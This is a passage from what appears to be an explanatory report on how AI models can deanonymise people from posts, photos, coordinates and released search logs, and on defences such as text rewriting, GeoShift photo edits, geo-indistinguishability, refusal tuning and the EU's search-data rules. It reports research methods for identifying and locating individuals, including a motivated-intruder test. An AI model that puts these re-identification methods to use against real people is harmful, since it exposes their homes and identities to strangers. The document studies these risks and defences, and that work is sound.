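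The size of the place matters too. If the structural engineer lived in a town of 50,000 instead of Melbourne, the job and age group alone would narrow the candidates to about six people. But location adds nothing if the intruder already knows the employer and that employer has only one office. For the scientists Li identified, the research project was much more informative than a city would have been.

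### Who can still rely on a pseudonym

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms do not provide meaningful protection online. This is a reasonable warning for people who write about their work and have a public professional profile. Their experiments do not show that the conclusion holds for everyone, because they mostly tested people who had made their identities easy to check.

Wen and Li's results suggest that people with public profiles are easier to identify. The best models identified almost half of the people in the fictional interviews, all of whom had web pages about them, but Wen and Li found matches for only 3.4 per cent of Anthropic's real interviewees. The test on real interviewees used a smaller model and a stricter rule for accepting matches, so public profiles may not explain the whole difference.

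Fame seems to matter less than having a distinctive public record. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51 per cent of the professors but 6 per cent of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together usually fit one person, while many actors share the same film credit. The actors' interviews also contained a smaller share of their known details than most other groups' interviews did, which probably made the actors harder to identify.

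A shop assistant who appears on no staff page and has never published anything would be much harder to name, because there may be no public record to match with the posts. None of these studies measured how often agents identify such people. An intruder could still identify them by linking two of their accounts if one contains their name. A failed attempt can also harm someone else. When the right name appeared in the search results but Wen and Li's models did not choose it, the models named another person in 82 per cent of cases.

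## What users and model makers can do before a post is shared

Most people who do not want others to find them would rather change what they post than stop posting. A statistical agency with a risky file has four main tools: removing values, coarsening them, adding random error and substituting false ones. Someone who posts a comment or a photo is usually its only custodian and can use the same tools in different forms.

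| Tool | Statistical agency | Comment | Photo | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing | Withholds a table | Leaves out the intersection | Covers a sign | Hides the start of a run |
| Coarsening | Groups ages into bands | Says "Australia", not "Melbourne" | Blurs the background | Rounds to the nearest kilometre |
| Adding noise | Puts random error in counts | No obvious equivalent | Changes pixels at random | Moves the point at random |
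| Substituting | Swaps similar households | Mentions another city's customs | Changes the words on a sign | Gives a false position |

An agency has the whole file and can count how many people share each combination of attributes. A person writing a comment sees only their own posts and can't easily tell which details are rare. Random error is also harder to use, because a comment contains no count to add it to.

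### Rewriting a comment

Deleting the names of people and places from a post does not remove other clues to the writer's location. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see the "left shark" after their final exams. The phrase refers to an incident in the half-time show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. A model trained on text about the show can infer the city, even though software that looks for place names would find none to delete.

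The researchers alternated two models. One infers the writer's personal attributes and explains which words it relied on, and the other rewrites those words. The first model then repeats its inference on the new version. They tested this on 426 of the labelled Reddit profiles from their 2023 experiment. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 per cent of the labels from the original text, 66.3 per cent after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked names and other details, and 45.3 per cent after GPT-4 had rewritten the text three times.

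Rewriting hid cities much better than countries:

| Location labels that GPT-4 still inferred | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| After masking | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| After one round of rewriting | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| After three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

The city percentages are consistent with 73 labels, of which GPT-4 inferred 18 after masking and one after three rounds of rewriting. The improvement is clear, although the sample is small. Staab and colleagues suggest that references to a city are more specific and so easier to remove than signs of a country, such as spelling and prices, which are often spread through the whole text.

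To measure how much the protection damaged the text, the researchers asked 50 people to score 200 altered texts, all based on invented posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, masking scored 0.38 for readability and 0.47 for preserving the meaning, while rewriting scored 0.89 and 0.73. Further rewriting lost more of the meaning, with the score falling from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. A commuter complaining about a hook turn could write "waiting to turn" and lose very little, but someone asking how to make a hook turn safely can't drop the phrase without losing the question.

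GPT-4 both rewrote the texts and tried to infer personal details from the rewritten versions, so the test does not show how well those versions would hold up against a stronger model or one with web search. The profiles were also short, at most about 700 words, and an intruder may have years of older comments that nobody has rewritten. Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee against a more capable adversary. It costs less than 3.5 cents per comment for each round. Llama 3.1 70B did nearly as well as GPT-4, and because it is an open model, users can run it without sending the original text to a company.

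The remaining tool for text is to substitute false clues. *IncogniText* (2024) describes a method that rewrites text so that a reader infers a wrong value, such as the wrong city, and reports that it reduced the leakage of private attributes by more than 90 per cent. False clues also worked better than masking in the experiment with fictional interviews. But the writer has to mislead everyone in the conversation, including people who might have had useful advice about the real intersection. A reader may also notice the inconsistency if older posts mention Melbourne and new ones hint at Adelaide.

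### Estimating how many people a text still fits

*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate whether a text has been rewritten enough to protect privacy. The method converts an attacker's guesses into a list of candidates that includes the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

The auditor needs a set of texts whose subjects are known, a pool of candidates and a simulated attacker that gives each candidate a probability. For each text, the auditor adds the right person's probability to those of all other candidates whose probability is at least as high. With n texts and an accepted error rate of α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of these totals. With 99 texts and an error rate of 5 per cent, this is the 95th smallest.

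Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and the attacker gives the four leading candidates for a new text probabilities of 50, 25, 10 and 8 per cent. The running totals are 0.50, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.93, so the first three candidates stay on the list. If the new text is of the same kind as the other 99, the total for its true subject is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. There is therefore a 95 per cent chance that this total is among the lowest 95 and the right person is on the list.

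The researchers tried this on 1,268 court cases. The list typically contained all 1,268 when the attacker knew only basic facts about each case, and just one when the attacker had keywords from it. Removing quasi-identifiers from the released texts lengthened the keyword attacker's list to four. How well the documents were protected depended on what the attacker already knew, as the prediction about auxiliary information would suggest.

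The guarantee assumes that the new text is exchangeable with the earlier ones, meaning that they could have come in any order. It also assumes that the real attacker works like the simulated one and that the right person is in the pool.

The researchers also broke these assumptions on purpose. In a test on blogs, they set the threshold for an attacker with ten known posts per author, then used an attacker with only one. The list contained the right author 83.5 per cent of the time instead of the intended 95. In another test, they cut the pool to 50 candidates to save computing time, which left the right person out of 16 per cent of the pools. The list then contained the right person only 84 per cent of the time. Even when the assumptions hold, the 95 per cent is an average over many texts, so the method may fail more often for an unusual one.

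Huang and colleagues compare the list with the group of matching records in k-anonymity. The comparison can mislead because the people on the list are not equally likely. In a test on short biographies with 1,000 candidates, the list typically had 264 names, but the attacker's first choice was right 36 per cent of the time. A writer told that 264 people fit their text would probably feel much safer than they were.

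A hospital that wants to release case notes may have the list of patients and the many earlier notes that the method requires. It could withhold or rewrite any note whose list of possible patients is too short. Someone posting a comment doesn't have this kind of data, though a large forum could perhaps run the audit for its users.

### Changing what a photo shows

A few small details, such as the text on a sign, often let a model locate a photo precisely. A user can change those details without changing the rest of the scene. Shi and colleagues built a tool called GeoShift that does this in three steps. A model first lists what should stay the same, such as the climate, vegetation and density of buildings, and chooses a false place that matches. It then plans a few edits that point to that place, and an image editor makes them.

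In one example, GeoShift edited a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego so that a model placed it in Sydney. GeoShift renamed the ship, replaced its American flag with an Australian one, changed two other pieces of text and added a faint watermark naming Sydney.

The researchers compared GeoShift with simpler methods on their 525 outdoor photos, using GPT-5-mini as the attacker.

| Treatment | Placed within 1 km | Placed within 25 km |
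|---|---|---|
| None | 16.95% | 48.38% |
| Removing the telling details | 10.86% | 44.00% |
| Adding only the false watermark | 15.62% | 43.62% |
| Redrawing the picture to suggest the false place | 9.52% | 33.90% |
| GeoShift | 2.48% | 9.14% |

Removing details did little to hide which city a photo was taken in, because the remaining details were still accurate. With Gemini-3-Flash as the attacker, GeoShift reduced the share of photos located to within a kilometre from 25.71 to 3.81 per cent and raised the median error from 9 to 1,156 kilometres.

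Attackers who know about GeoShift can adapt. The researchers tried telling the models to compare the overall appearance of the scene, to discard clues that conflicted with the rest, or to give three answers instead of one. Asking for three answers worked best. At least one answer was within a kilometre of the true location for 9.0 per cent of the photos with Gemini-3-Flash and 5.1 per cent with GPT-5-mini. For 24 and 27 per cent, at least one was within 25 kilometres, which is in or around the real city. An intruder would still have to choose among the three answers.

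Shi and colleagues also examined photos that GeoShift had failed to protect. In 65 per cent of these cases, the attacking model had detected that the clues were inconsistent and rejected the false ones. The other photos contained something too distinctive for small edits to hide.

Both problems are probably worse for an account with many photos. If GeoShift moves one picture of a street to Sydney and the next to Cape Town, the contradiction reveals that someone has edited them. Shi and colleagues propose choosing one false place for all photos from the same location, but they have not tested this. They also assume that the attacker sees no captions or older posts, although people often leave these online.

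GeoShift costs between 3 and 6 cents per photo and takes less than a minute. The researchers' measures of visual similarity suggest that the better version changes pictures very little, but even a small edit, such as a different flag, makes the photo false. A friend who was there may notice, and a stranger may share the picture as a genuine record of Sydney. A convincing false street could also lead a stalker to somebody else's home. Shi and colleagues mention a milder option, a program that only warns users about risky details and leaves the decision to them. This would avoid falsifying photos, but users would have to crop or withhold some of them.

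Users can also write on the photo that nobody may use it for geolocation. Zhang and colleagues tested such a notice on o3 and on GEO-Detective, their agent for locating photos. The share of "unknown" answers rose from 33 to 94 per cent for o3 alone and from 21 to 84 per cent for the agent. But the notice leaves the clues in the photo, so it works only with a model that follows it.

Their other defences were much less effective. Writing a false place name on the picture reduced the share of photos for which o3 named the right country from 50 to 39 per cent, but the share for which it named the right city stayed at 27 per cent. Small symbols meant to disrupt the model changed its accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Both treatments also made o3 answer more often. Altering the location data stored in the file did not reduce accuracy. GeoShift's false details may work better than a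 false label because they fit the scene, although the two studies used different photos and models.

Adding noise to a photo has not worked well either. Luo and colleagues found that random noise made models less certain only when it was strong enough to spoil the picture. Noise designed to make a model refuse did suppress answers, but it interfered with the model's reading of text. Blurring the most obvious clues left others in view.

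### Adding noise to coordinates

Coordinates are the one kind of trace here for which a simple formal guarantee is available. Geo-indistinguishability, which Andrés and colleagues proposed in 2013, adapts differential privacy to a single position. The app publishes a random point near the true one. Let x and x′ be two possible true positions, d(x, x′) the distance between them, and M(x) the point that the app publishes when the user is at x. The guarantee is that for every pair of positions and every area S,

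P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^(ε·d(x, x′)) × P(M(x′) ∈ S).

The closer two positions are, the harder it must be to tell them apart. If the app sets ε to (ln 2)/200, or about 0.0035 per metre, any published point can be at most twice as likely to come from one of two houses 200 metres apart as from the other. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand can then be at most 67 per cent sure which is the right one. For two houses a kilometre apart, the limit is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely, which allows the reader to be up to 97 per cent sure. This setting therefore hides the house but not necessarily the district. The standard form of noise moves the published point an average of 2/ε, or about 577 metres, from the true one.

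Drawing a new false point for each post weakens the protection, as with repeated visits in GPS records. After ten posts from the same home, the limit for houses 200 metres apart rises from 2 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An app can prevent this by drawing one false point for the home and reusing it. Similarly, a fitness app protects a home better by keeping one privacy zone than by creating new ones.

Nobody has an equivalent for photos or sentences that leaves them useful. The inequality requires a set of possible true positions and a known probability of publishing each result from each position. For the hook-turn comment, this means knowing how likely the same person would have been to publish the same words if they lived in Adelaide. A model that rewrites the comment can't calculate this, and it may miss a clue that another model would detect. One can apply differential privacy to a whole text, but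 Huang and colleagues note that such guarantees are often so cautious that the data lose much of their usefulness.

### How often models decline to locate photos

Model makers can also protect people who have taken no precautions, by having the model refuse or answer less precisely. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) argues against refusing every request. It starts from contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people share it. Someone who posts a picture of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas presumably doesn't mind others knowing where it is, but someone photographed at a protest may mind very much.

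Human annotators decided for each of 1,200 photos whether a model should give the exact place, give only the city or country, or decline. The researchers then asked 14 models where each photo was taken. The table shows the results for four of the models, all from 2025.

| Model | Answer too precise | Answer too vague | Located a photo it should have declined | Same, after step-by-step questions |
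|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.6% | 7.1% | 83.5% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.6% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 | 38.9% | 11.4% | 72.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5% | 39.2% | 20.4% | 37.7% |

The answers of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the annotators' judgement about equally often, for 49.7 and 49.3 per cent of the photos. When they did not match, o3 mostly revealed too much and Claude Sonnet 4 too little. Newer models may behave differently.

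The annotators' judgements may not match what the people in the photos would want. Their guidelines made refusal the default for children, unlawful acts and politically sensitive events. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but perhaps mainly because the guidelines were clear.

A model that declines a request may answer when someone asks differently. In DoxBench, the set of photos taken in California, GPT-4o rarely gave an address. When Luo and colleagues asked it to reason about the visible clues first, it gave one for 74 per cent of the photos it had not answered before. It placed only 12 per cent of those photos precisely, so it may have left many of them unanswered at first because it could not locate them.

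### Teaching models how much to say

In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make four small open models answer only as precisely as annotators thought right. They found that a simple statistical reading of a model's internal state just before it answered gave the appropriate level of precision for 54 to 59 per cent of photos, compared with 28 to 47 per cent for the models' own answers.

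They used this reading to decide whether each answer should be vaguer or more precise, then shifted the model's internal state in that direction while it wrote. This method, called steering, leaves the model's trained parameters unchanged. They compared steering with adding a privacy policy to the model's instructions and with fine-tuning, which retrains the model on examples of good answers. The results below are for Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, on 243 test photos.

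| Method | Matched the annotators | Located a photo it should have declined |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.3% | 82.7% |
| Privacy policy in the instructions | 48.8% | 86.6% |
| Steering | 58.5% | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 64.2% | 29.6% |

Telling the model about privacy norms made almost no difference. Fine-tuning worked best here, but it can damage other abilities. Another of the four models answered 44 per cent of ordinary questions about pictures correctly after fine-tuning, compared with 75 per cent under steering. Steering beat fine-tuning on two of the four models, but even when Chen and colleagues supplied the right level of detail for every photo, the steered models matched it only 65 to 74 per cent of the time.

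Larger commercial models might respond better to either method. But anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out the steering, so steering is most useful when the provider controls access to the model.

### What refusals cost

Caution makes a model less useful to people with good reasons to ask. In Yang and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 placed 10 per cent of the photos within a kilometre when asked a plain question, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-5. Privacy International, which is mainly concerned with the risks, lists investigative journalism among the technology's possible benefits. Journalists and human rights investigators often need to check where someone photographed an attack or a demonstration. Yang and colleagues' guidelines called for refusal for some scenes, including protests, but the picture itself does not show whether a reporter or the secret police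 uploaded it.

Limiting a model to approximate locations could make it less useful to blind people. Someone who points a phone at a street and asks where they are needs the name on the sign, not "a city in Australia". An app could give a precise answer whenever the phone's own position shows that the user is standing there, since the answer would reveal nothing beyond the location data already on the phone. This would not help a journalist with a photo from another country. A provider could give approved investigators a less restricted model, but it would then have to decide who counts as an investigator.

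A provider can also forbid customers from locating people without their consent. This rule is hard to enforce for individual photos, because the model has no way to check whether the person asking took the picture or has permission. Privacy International finds gaps in accountability for these systems and calls for a common approach to assessing and reducing the risks.

If only some companies restrict their models, an intruder can use another one. In DoxBench, the open model Llama 4 Maverick gave an address for 89 per cent of the photos but placed only 7.5 per cent precisely, compared with 19.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals by the most accurate models would therefore have protected some people even if every intruder had switched to Llama. This benefit shrinks as open models become more accurate, while the refusals still hinder journalists and blind users.

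## A protected search dataset put to the test

European law will soon require Google to share records of people's searches with its rivals, after extensive changes to hide who made them. Unlike most of the traces discussed so far, these records are held by a company with a legal duty to protect them. A company that holds billions of searches can decide who receives them and on what terms, as well as alter their contents, while someone who posts a comment can change only its wording. In autumn 2026, a research team used AI tools to try to identify the people behind the search records.

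### Why Google has to share searches

Search engines improve by recording what people look for and which results they choose. Google has held more than 90 per cent of the European market for decades, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, so its rivals have far less data to learn from, especially on rare searches. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on dominant online platforms, therefore requires Google to share data on searches, results and clicks with other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web. Google must first anonymise searchers' personal data.

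Google's first offer, in March 2024, included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text. This removed between 90 and 100 per cent of distinct searches. According to the trade publication PPC Land, only one company took a licence, and it bought only a small sample. The offer was safe but almost useless, so in July 2026 the Commission specified the protections itself.

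A 2006 release by the internet company AOL shows why search data need protection. The company published about 20 million searches by around 650,000 users, replacing each username with a pseudonym. Journalists identified one woman from her searches. Each person's searches were still grouped under one pseudonym, so readers could combine the clues in them.

The Commission's rules break up these histories and make the remaining details coarser.

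| Step | What Google must do | Effect on location |
|---|---|---|
| Remove attributes | Delete account, device and IP identifiers and the time of day | Removes results that show the user's exact position or directions to or from home |
| Remove rare searches | Delete any search with a word, name or number that 50 or fewer signed-in users searched for in 13 months, and the longest 5 per cent in each language | Removes most street addresses and coordinates |
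| Coarsen the rest | Ensure that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, language and type of device that day | Gives only a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people, or the country if the group is too small |
| Break up histories | Link at most three closely related searches | Makes it hard to collect one person's location clues |

The location rules became much stricter after consultation. PPC Land reports that an April draft allowed map cells as small as three square kilometres if each contained at least 1,000 signed-in users, only 50 of whom had to share the same language and device type.

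The rule of 1,000 is a form of k-anonymity, but it does not cover the text of the search. Each word has to be fairly common, but the combination can still be unique. Hundreds of people may have searched for a certain Polish village and millions for library opening hours, but only one person may have searched for both while staying in Barcelona. The Commission decided against applying k-anonymity to the text and the other details together because that would have made the data much less useful.

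Contracts address some of the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data apart from their other systems, log all access and delete the data after 13 months. They may not link the data to other sources or try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check recipients before they receive any data, again within six months and then every year. These rules mainly reduce the probability of an attempt in the formula for risk, while the changes to the data reduce the probability that an attempt succeeds.

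### The search for 98,501 people

In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tested how well the changes work. They used a motivated intruder test, in which people with ordinary means try to identify individuals in supposedly anonymous data. Six researchers spent three weeks trying to identify people from searches made in France, Spain, Poland, Germany, Ireland and Belgium between March and August 2026.

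The researchers started from named people, mostly conference speakers or authors. From public sources, they compiled each person's job, employer, home town, languages and hobbies, along with the region and dates of an event the person had attended. Gemini, Google's AI model, picked out distinctive terms from these profiles. The researchers then retrieved searches that contained those terms and matched on region, language and week. Gemini then proposed links between searches and people.

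Travel was useful because it distinguishes people from their neighbours. Thousands of residents may look up their own town's waste collection times, but few do so from a conference in another region. The released region shows where the person was, and the search terms suggest where they live.

The team proposed matches for 1,972 of the 98,501 people. Google checked these against the accounts behind the searches and confirmed at least one correct link for 93 people, a recall of 0.094 per cent, or about one person in 1,060. The confirmed matches typically involved a single search or a short chain of searches, so they rarely revealed much of a person's search history.

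Precision was also low, with only 4.7 per cent of the proposed matches confirmed. An intruder without Google's help would have had about 21 names for every confirmed one and no reliable way to choose among them. Leaving out the matches that Google could not check at all, a final review of Gemini's suggestions by hand raised precision from 5.2 to 11.3 per cent but lowered recall from 0.122 to 0.045 per cent. The agent in the Swiss experiment with GPS records did far better on both measures.

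The work took 283 hours, or about 3 hours and €105 per confirmed match. D'Entremont and colleagues think this is too little to deter a motivated intruder. The cost is still roughly 20 times that of a correct name in the Swiss experiment, and it excludes the AI model and Google's checking. Without Google's checking, a real intruder would need another way to tell the right names from the wrong ones.

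The targets had unusually detailed public profiles, so most other people would probably be harder for a stranger to find. Someone who knew the person might do better, but the team's ethics board ruled out attempts on friends and family. In an earlier test of UK census tables, which the researchers describe, 59 of the 81 claims concerned family and friends, and about half of all the claims were correct. A rival search engine would also have its own users' search histories, which the team did not have, though the contracts forbid linking them to Google's data.

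The researchers also tried to identify the people behind unusual searches. They investigated 24 searches or groups of searches and proposed two names, both with the lowest confidence. Google checked matches only in batches of at least ten, so nobody verified these two. The test therefore gives no success rate for this kind of attack.

### Whether 0.094 per cent is low enough

Before the test, the researchers set a limit of 0.47 per cent for what one team could find. They began with 5 per cent, the strictest limit they knew of in standards for sensitive data that are not public. They then lowered it, because a test on real data misses some matches. If each of two facts about a person has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, both are right about 90 per cent of the time. In past studies, researchers could verify only 23 per cent of suspected matches. This gives

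0.05 × 0.90 × 0.23 ≈ 0.01,

or a limit of 1 per cent on the overall risk.

The next step allows for the chance that nobody tries. The researchers took the probability of deliberate misuse as 30 per cent, a common default for data under similar controls, and the probability of a data breach as 12.6 per cent, based on US health records. If V is the share of people whom intruders could identify, the condition is

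1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V) ≤ 0.01,

which gives V = 2.35 per cent. The researchers also assumed that five teams might attack the data and mostly find different people. Each team's share is then about 2.35/5 = 0.47 per cent.

With the measured success rate, the risk from one team is approximately

R = (0.3 + 0.126) × 0.094% = 0.04%,

or about one in 2,500 for each person targeted. Five equally successful teams that found different people would raise it to 0.2 per cent, and it would take 25 to reach the limit of 1 per cent. The probabilities of misuse and breach are rough guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on them. Even if an attempt were certain, five teams would produce a risk of only 0.47 per cent.

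A more serious doubt is that Google could neither confirm nor rule out a match for 761 people, often because the person who searched was not signed in. The result depends on how many of these matches were right.

| Assumption about the 761 unclear cases | People identified | Share of targets |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 93 | 0.094% |
| Right as often as the clear cases (7.7%) | about 151 | 0.15% |
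| All right | 854 | 0.867% |

The last figure is above the limit of 0.47 per cent, but the comparison is unfair. The researchers had cut the limit by more than three quarters because most matches cannot be verified. That reduction no longer makes sense if every unverified match counts as correct, and without it the limit would be about 2.2 per cent. It is also implausible that all the unverified matches were correct when more than nine in ten of those that could be checked were wrong.

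One region, around Mechelen in Belgium, exceeded the limit at 0.671 per cent, but this was one confirmed match among 149 people. A more general weakness is that the limit is a conventional percentage that doesn't account for how many people are involved. If the measured rate held for a million people with similar profiles, intruders could find 940 of them, although at 3 hours each this would take about 2,800 hours.

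### Who paid for the test

Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study, provided the data and was the only party able to verify the matches. D'Entremont and colleagues state that the company had no role in the design, the attacks or the interpretation. Alphabet returned only totals, so no one outside the company could examine its decision on a particular match.

Alphabet had opposed the Commission's plan, arguing that data must be anonymous before they leave Google and that contracts cannot make up for weak protection. It also said its own team had re-identified people from the April version in less than two hours. That exercise involved 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts over at least two months. PPC Land reports that Alphabet contacted more than 60 organisations and individuals about the public consultation and confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part.

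Alphabet funded the study, and a high success rate would have supported its objections, which makes the low rate more credible. But Alphabet now has to share the data, so it would also benefit from evidence that sharing is safe. The study's other main conclusion, that the Commission's protections have gaps, suits Alphabet better.

The researchers had also taken positions of their own. One of them, Khaled El Emam, had argued that people are hard to single out in large location files. Another, Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, co-wrote *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, a critical reading of the April draft, with Lison and Sánchez. On the other side, the privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design the protections, thinks Alphabet's tests ignored the contracts and used more resources than a real recipient would.

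### What European law counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as anonymous in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about an EU banking agency that had shared data without names. According to Joshi, Brookes and Young's summary of the ruling in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, the same data can be personal in one organisation's hands and anonymous in another's. Whether it is personal depends on the means each organisation is reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

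The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, responded in July 2026 with a draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a means of identifying people does not count if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice because it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort or is illegal. A contractual ban is not equivalent to a legal one, and may only supplement technical protection. The Board also warns against relying on a supposed lack of motivation to identify people, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of doing so.

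Data pass the draft's test if they meet three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** no combination of attributes is unique to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match the data to information about the same person in another source.
- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

If the data fail one of these criteria, they may still be anonymous, but the organisation must check whether the failure would actually let someone identify a person. It can apply the criteria in two ways. In the simplified approach, it ignores differences in what possible readers know and can do, so it may treat data as personal when they are not legally personal. In the contextual approach, it examines each likely reader separately, which is closer to the legal standard, but it can miss something a reader knows.

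The search data almost certainly fail the first criterion, because many searches are unique. Whether they are anonymous therefore depends on what recipients could do with them. An average of 0.094 per cent is not enough to show that they are anonymous, because the draft requires the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for everyone in the data. In one of the draft's examples, however, someone correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of their many guesses is right, and the draft does not count this as a successful inference. An intruder with 21 names for each confirmed match is in a similar position.

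### When a guess about a person counts

Section 3.4.3, on inference, comes closest to addressing when a better guess is a disclosure. A guess is specific if it concerns a single person who is identified or identifiable. To be meaningful as well, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, rely on the data in question, and be something nobody could have obtained from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

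In the draft's example of a guess that does not count, someone guesses, because green is a popular colour, that a man called Connor likes it. This only applies a general pattern to him. By contrast, if a 24-hour GPS track without a name shows one user in the same residential building every night and the same commercial building during working hours, conclusions about where that user lives and works are specific and meaningful.

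In harder cases, the organisation has to work out where the guess came from. If nobody can trace the source, the organisation can produce the data with and without the person's record and see whether the guess still works without it. Defenders of differential privacy preferred this comparison in the census dispute. If the original data no longer exists, the organisation can try to show that general knowledge would have been enough to make the guess.

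The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. In November, d'Entremont and colleagues were still using the July text and noted that the responses might lead to changes relevant to their analysis. In *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the law firm Sidley expects the final version to keep much of the draft, based on what happened with earlier guidelines.

### The missing test for inference

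The Commission used three tests of its own to judge whether the technical protections were strong enough. The tests were whether an intruder could find a chosen person's searches, name the person behind a search picked at random, or name many people by fairly simple methods. In all three, the intruder has to connect a search to a person. D'Entremont and colleagues point out that none explicitly covers learning something about a person without finding their searches.

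Suppose most of the Estonian-language searches in one Spanish region concern jobs at the same shipyard. Anyone who knows an Estonian speaker there can guess where that person works. A minimum of 1,000 users does not prevent a homogeneity attack like this one. Removing one person's searches would hardly change the guess, so it would probably count as a general pattern under the EDPB's comparison. The comparison would also reveal conclusions that do depend on one person's searches, but Google would have to run the whole process again without those searches. The researchers could not do this, so their 0.094 per cent covers only identity disclosure.

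The gap also affects location. Alphabet objected that the words of a search or the web address of a result can point to a more precise place than the released region. The Commission answered that such a clue does not show who in the region made the search. This is a good answer to the risk that someone will identify the searcher, but it does not address what the clue might reveal about a person the reader of the data already has in mind.

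The Commission's rules also protect only the people who search, so the data will still contain personal information about the people they search for, and recipients remain subject to the GDPR.

### A stranger with a public post

Suppose European law applies to the hook-turn comment, and a stranger asks a model where the commenter lives. The EDPB wrote its criteria for organisations that want to treat data as anonymous, and nobody has claimed that the comment is anonymous.

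It is probably personal data from the start. Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without a name. The stranger can reply to the account or follow its later posts. If someone had copied the comment without the username, a web search for its wording might lead back to the account. At a few cents per profile, the effort would be hard to call disproportionate.

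The guess would also count as specific and meaningful. It concerns the holder of one account, and where someone lives can affect their interests. It also relies on the comment as well as general knowledge about hook turns. If a forum had released the comment as anonymous data, the data would probably have failed the criterion on inference.

There was no such release to test, so the law has to control what the stranger does with the comment. A company that profiles commenters needs a legal basis under the GDPR, even though the comments are public. A private person may not need one, because the GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities. Unlike Google's rivals, who must pass an audit before they see any searches, the stranger isn't audited. The writer will probably never learn that anyone asked a model about the comment.
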